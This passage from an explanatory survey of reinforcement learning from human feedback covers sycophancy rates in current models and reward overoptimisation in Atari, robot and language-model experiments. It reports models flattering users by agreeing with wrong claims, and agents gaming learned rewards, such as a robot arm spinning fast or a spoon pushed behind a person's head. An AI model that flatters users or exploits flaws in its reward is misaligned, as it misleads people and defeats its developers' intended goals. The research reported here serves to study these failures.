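Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels are more biased towards agreement when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. For example, someone who believes muscle turns into fat may think the agreeing answer is correct. The evidence from the three preference datasets is mixed. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own questions, favoured agreement with invalid moral claims far more than HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did. Across all claims, however, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more.

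### How newer models behave

Sycophancy persists in current models, but its rate varies widely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on messages designed to invite agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent across models. Placing a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

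Sycophancy shows little sign of declining steadily across model generations. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested offered more points in support of the user than against, with no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini models became more sycophantic between versions 2.0 and 2.5, then returned to about the 2.0 level in version 3.0.

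How models rank on sycophancy depends heavily on how the user applies pressure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on moral questions. The user either stated the opposite opinion or questioned the answer without giving one. A fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than a repeat of the question with no pushback, while a mild challenge added only 4.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13.1 points for the opposing opinion and 21.7 for the mild challenge. Across ten of the models, how easily a model gave in to one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to how easily it gave in to the other, so a single sycophancy score can be misleading.

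### Remedies

Replacing human raters with a language model does not automatically remove their bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the instructions rewarded agreement, and one favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. A small model trained on 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent when trained on their opposites. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

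Changing what the judge is asked can also help. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that Claude 2's preference model scored, it selected less sycophantic answers. Both versions fell well short of an ideal judge. With 4,096 sycophantic candidates for each of the hardest misconceptions, the unmodified preference model picked an untruthful answer about 75 per cent of the time, while a judge that always chose a truthful answer when one was available would do so about 25 per cent of the time.

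Raters could also write down their reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write a critique before choosing an answer. When these models chose correctly, their critiques were still flawed 20 to 30 per cent of the time. Rewarding the models for making the same main points as human critics improved their choices. Written reasons might reveal that a rater chose an answer for its warmth despite an error, but the study did not test the method on sycophancy. People can also give confident reasons for choices they never made, as Wu's swapped answers showed.

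Bhattacharjee and colleagues sensibly propose rebalancing the data so that it does not favor agreeing with the user when the user is wrong, but they have not tried it. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, write that no fix during training is yet established, citing experiments in which models trained on carefully filtered data still became sycophantic.

Simply telling a model to put accuracy first can make it less considerate of users. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for agreement over five messages. They scored truthfulness separately from whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings. Without extra instructions, the models tended to give in. When told to prioritise accuracy, they became cold and dismissive.

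## What happens when a policy is optimised hard against the learned reward

When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. An agent that moves at random often misses the ball and seldom beats its opponent, so the early comparisons probably contained far more evidence about missing than about scoring. The researchers attribute the bizarre behaviour to maximising a learned reward that captured only part of the true reward.

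Researchers call the learned reward the *proxy reward*. They score results with the *gold reward*, which they treat as the truth. In Pong, the gold reward is the game score. *Overoptimisation* is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but the gold reward falls.

### Why test accuracy gives little warning

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons. These come from the same behaviour as the training comparisons, but the policy moves towards whatever behaviour the reward model scores highest.

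Suppose a reward model scores answers well, except that it gives one in 1,000 a far higher score than it deserves. Only 0.2 per cent of random pairs contain such an answer, so the model could still predict more than 99 per cent of choices correctly. But if a program generates 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will pick an overrated answer 63 per cent of the time. With 10,000 answers, it will almost always do so.

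Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse because it also produces behaviour that the original policy would never have shown. No comparison covers that behaviour, so its score depends on how the reward network extrapolates.

### Frozen and updated reward models in nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of new comparisons. They used six of the 2017 games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where random exploration rarely finds any reward. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player and then learned from comparisons, most of them made by a synthetic rater. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, with 500 at the start and 6,300 spread over 50 million steps. The paper assumes that people can provide 750 labels an hour, so the full schedule would take about nine hours of work.

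The combined method beat pure imitation in seven games, and its agents outscored the expert in Pong and Enduro. The Pong result is less impressive because the expert lost by an average of eight points. A version with extra automatic labels ranking the expert's clips above the agent's early play scored 35,000 in Hero and 500 in Seaquest. The same learning algorithm scored 106,000 and 12,400 when trained on the games' own points.

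The researchers then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch. The new agent didn't do significantly better in any game than an agent whose reward model kept changing, even though having a finished reward model from the beginning should have made training easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and its predicted reward rose dramatically while its game score collapsed.

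One weakness of the learned rewards was their timing. They matched the game's points fairly well over 1,000 steps, but less well over 25. Suppose a reward model starts giving reward shortly before the player picks up a treasure. This makes little difference over a whole game, but an agent could learn to collect the reward by repeatedly approaching the treasure and backing away without picking it up.

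When raters keep comparing clips during training, they see such a trick as soon as it becomes common and can prefer clips without it. Ibarz and colleagues still saw temporary drops in score while the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong, but they found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. They conclude that continuing feedback is effective at preventing such exploitation in Atari games.

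This is good evidence that freezing the reward model is risky, but weaker evidence that human raters would catch every trick. That is because the synthetic rater read the true score and labelled new clips after every round of training, while the human contractors labelled clips only about every 12 rounds and could miss tricks that were not obvious in the clips.

### Human labels that trapped the agent

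Human comparisons worked better than synthetic ones only in BeamRider, and they did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. To find out how much of the gap came from careless mistakes, Ibarz and colleagues made the synthetic rater give wrong answers at various rates. Error rates of 5 to 10 per cent, the range they observed in people, had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

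In some games, the contractors taught the agent a goal that differed from the game's score. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

Contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, presumably to encourage it, but this created what the paper calls "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. Similar encouragement had helped the 2017 agent in Enduro. Continuing human feedback did not free the trapped agents. Each game had only one run per human schedule, so the size of the difference from synthetic labels is uncertain.

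### Features that only go along with the goal

A reward model can also go wrong when it has plenty of labels and all of them are correct. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models on 52,326 synthetic comparisons for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on someone's arm. The comparisons covered every pair among 324 runs by an expert policy with varying amounts of random movement. The reward models' inputs included everything needed to calculate the true reward.

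| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success after training on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success after training on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward of the policy trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward of the policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

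In the last two rows, the learned reward was higher for the bad policies than for the good ones, so the failure can't be explained by reinforcement learning not finding good behaviour.

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Successful runs in the comparisons happened to involve slightly faster joints, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose it had learned

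$$\hat r = -\text{distance} + 0.02 \times \text{speed}$$

If speeds in the comparisons never exceed 5, the speed term adds at most 0.1 and rarely changes which run scores higher. But an arm spinning at a speed of 200, 0.5 away from the target, scores 3.5, while an arm resting on the target scores 0. The error in the speed term therefore determines the policy's final behaviour, even though it hardly affects the test pairs.

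The feeding robot moved its spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. In nearly all the runs, the spoon had approached the mouth from the front, where moving forwards always brought it closer. The reward model therefore learned to reward forward movement, even after the spoon had passed the mouth.

Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot but did not help the feeding robot, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth is relevant. The scratching robot improved dramatically when the reward model received an extra input indicating whether a proper scratch had occurred, but someone first had to define a proper scratch. The problem was much smaller for a simulated cheetah whose true reward depended almost entirely on its forward speed. With enough comparisons, the learned reward ranked policies in roughly the same order as the true reward.

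Higher test accuracy did not reliably lead to a better policy. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent. Tien and colleagues also measured how far learned rewards were from the true reward in the feeding task. On the behaviour in the comparisons, a model trained on slightly noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one trained on perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). A developer who looked only at the comparison data would therefore have chosen the noisy model, even though it was further from the true reward on the behaviour that reinforcement learning produced (0.164 against 0.130).

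### The rise and fall of gold reward

Measuring overoptimisation in language models is expensive because people would have to judge answers at many stages of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on up to 90,000 of those labels. The researchers then optimised answers against a proxy model and used the gold model to measure the real improvement.

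They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy model picks its favourite. They measured distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and found that these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

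The starting policy has a reward of zero. The constant $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement, and $\beta$ describes how quickly that improvement reverses. This $\beta$ is different from the $\beta$ in RLHF that sets the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 in best-of-$n$ sampling. The gold reward peaks at 1 when $d$ is 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 22,000 answers gives a $d$ of 3 and a gold reward of only 0.75. The proxy reward keeps rising after the peak, so the decline can't be detected from the proxy reward alone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

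Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 2 points above average on the gold reward. Half the apparent gain comes from noise, but choosing answers with higher proxy scores still helps. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, longer answers may always be better within the training data, but not once the policy writes far longer ones.

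Larger proxy models and more labels both reduced the problem, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at nearly the same KL divergence.

Methods that skip the separate reward model have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which models were trained to summarise Reddit posts with Direct Preference Optimization and two related methods, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew. When the limit on that divergence was loose, the best results came after only a quarter of the training data. How accurately a trained model ranked pairs of answers was almost unrelated to the quality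 of its own summaries.

### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

$$\text{gain} \approx c\,\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$$

$K$ is the KL budget (how far the policy may move from its starting point), $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $c$ is a constant.

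If answer quality follows a normal curve, the best of $N$ random answers is better than average by roughly $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations. A KL budget of $K$ allows a search among roughly $e^K$ answers, which gives the $\sqrt{K}$. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and, in this simplified model, give no information about the rest. Even perfect use of the labels can therefore do no better than finding the best of those $2M$, which gives the $\sqrt{\log M}$. The full theorem also accounts for only some of the compared answers being relevant to any given prompt.

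If the budget is large enough, squaring the number of comparisons doubles $\log M$ and multiplies the gain by $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The table applies the formula to the 5,000 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues priced at $36.

| Comparisons | Cost at the same rate | Gain relative to 5,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $36 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | $72 | 1.04 |
| 50,000 | $360 | 1.13 |
| 500,000 | $3,600 | 1.24 |
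| 25,000,000 | $180,000 | 1.41 |

Squaring the number of labels, from 5,000 to 25 million, thus increases the gain by 41 per cent. Doubling the original gain would take about 625 trillion labels.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could reach. Without label noise, the square root of $\log M$ accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in this peak. When noise changed a third of the labels, it accounted for 95 to 96 per cent.

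The experiment rules out gains proportional to the number of comparisons or to its square root, which accounted for only 57 and 80 per cent of the variation, respectively, for the smallest proxy. It is less decisive about the exact formula. Plain $\log M$ fitted that proxy almost as well without noise, at 99.0 against 99.2 per cent, and slightly better with noise. Each fit also included a free constant, so the real ratios may differ from those in the table. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so it didn't test the effect of more labels on the same prompts.

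The formula also predicts that the gain levels off once $K$ passes $\log M$, whereas Gao and colleagues measured a fall. The theory assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the labels. Such a proxy would not rate an unfamiliar answer highly without evidence, but real reward models do. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in step with $\log M$, so a developer who squares the number of comparisons can use about twice the budget. They tested this only by selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed policy, and they leave policy training and human labels to future work.

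### A gold model is not a person

These experiments isolate the errors that a proxy model makes in approximating the gold model. The gold model always gives the same answer the same score, so its labels satisfy most of the assumptions that human choices violate.

The gold model is also a network trained on human comparisons. If it scores long or flattering answers too highly, the experiment counts added wordiness as a real improvement, and people might see quality fall well before the gold reward drops. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the gap between what labels express and what people want, and cite the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball as an example. Optimisation can also amplify a slight bias among raters, as with sycophancy, even if the proxy reproduces their judgements perfectly.

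The curves are thus good evidence about how overoptimisation grows, but a developer whose labels come from people cannot use them to decide where to stop optimising.

### Fresh labels

The most direct remedy is to keep collecting comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate how much this would help, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. Splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, should raise the final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four.

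In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a gold model as the rater. In each round, they labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimised a small language model against it. After a single round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. When they reset the policy to its original weights before each round, the gold reward stayed positive in the fourth round even at high KL divergence. The improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained.

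Training on the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because it gave the reward model more data. Training on only the latest labels used the same amount of data as a single round but still worked much better, so using recent labels helps even without more data.

Resetting the policy each round also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised a second time and could not recover, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the last two rounds. New labels can correct the reward model, but the policy may already have lost the variety it needs to learn something better.

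Tien and colleagues had less success with their robot tasks. Over 50 rounds, they added runs from the latest policy to the comparisons, but the policies still performed poorly. They kept adjusting the same reward model and policy, which may have caused a similar problem. They describe the test as preliminary.

Recent work on language models updates the reward model and the policy much more often. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a shift from training reward models separately towards updating them together with the policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) updates both after every batch of 64 prompts, using simulated human feedback. Earlier algorithms of this kind collapse after some number of batches, which the paper prevents with an adjustment called an affirmative nudge. Frequent updates are therefore not enough on their own. New labels also cannot correct a trick that raters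 cannot see or a fault that they like.

### Several reward models and limits on KL divergence

Averaging several reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did, reduces what a policy gains by exploiting one model's mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that ensembles helped when a gold reward model supplied the labels. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human comparisons, found that ensembles reduced exploitation but did not prevent several specific forms of it.

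The likely reason is that models trained on similar data share many errors. If every comparison shows the spoon in front of the face, all the models can learn that further forwards is better, and they will all give a high score to a spoon behind the head. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports such a failure when several language models judged school mathematics. The combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but it kept rising after the share of correct answers began to fall.

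Limiting KL divergence keeps the policy close to behaviour that the comparisons cover. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It prevented some of the damage but did not raise the best gold reward available at a given KL distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Tien and colleagues tried a similar penalty on the robots, using a second network to estimate how far behaviour had moved from the comparisons. The agents exploited that network's errors too and performed even worse.

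KL divergence is also a crude measure of risk. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. A small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence, and a harmless change in wording can add a lot.

A limit on optimisation is still useful because it is easy to apply and slows the policy's move into unfamiliar behaviour. But to choose the limit, the developer has to know where quality peaks, which the proxy reward does not measure. Finding that point requires new human comparisons of answers from several stages of training.
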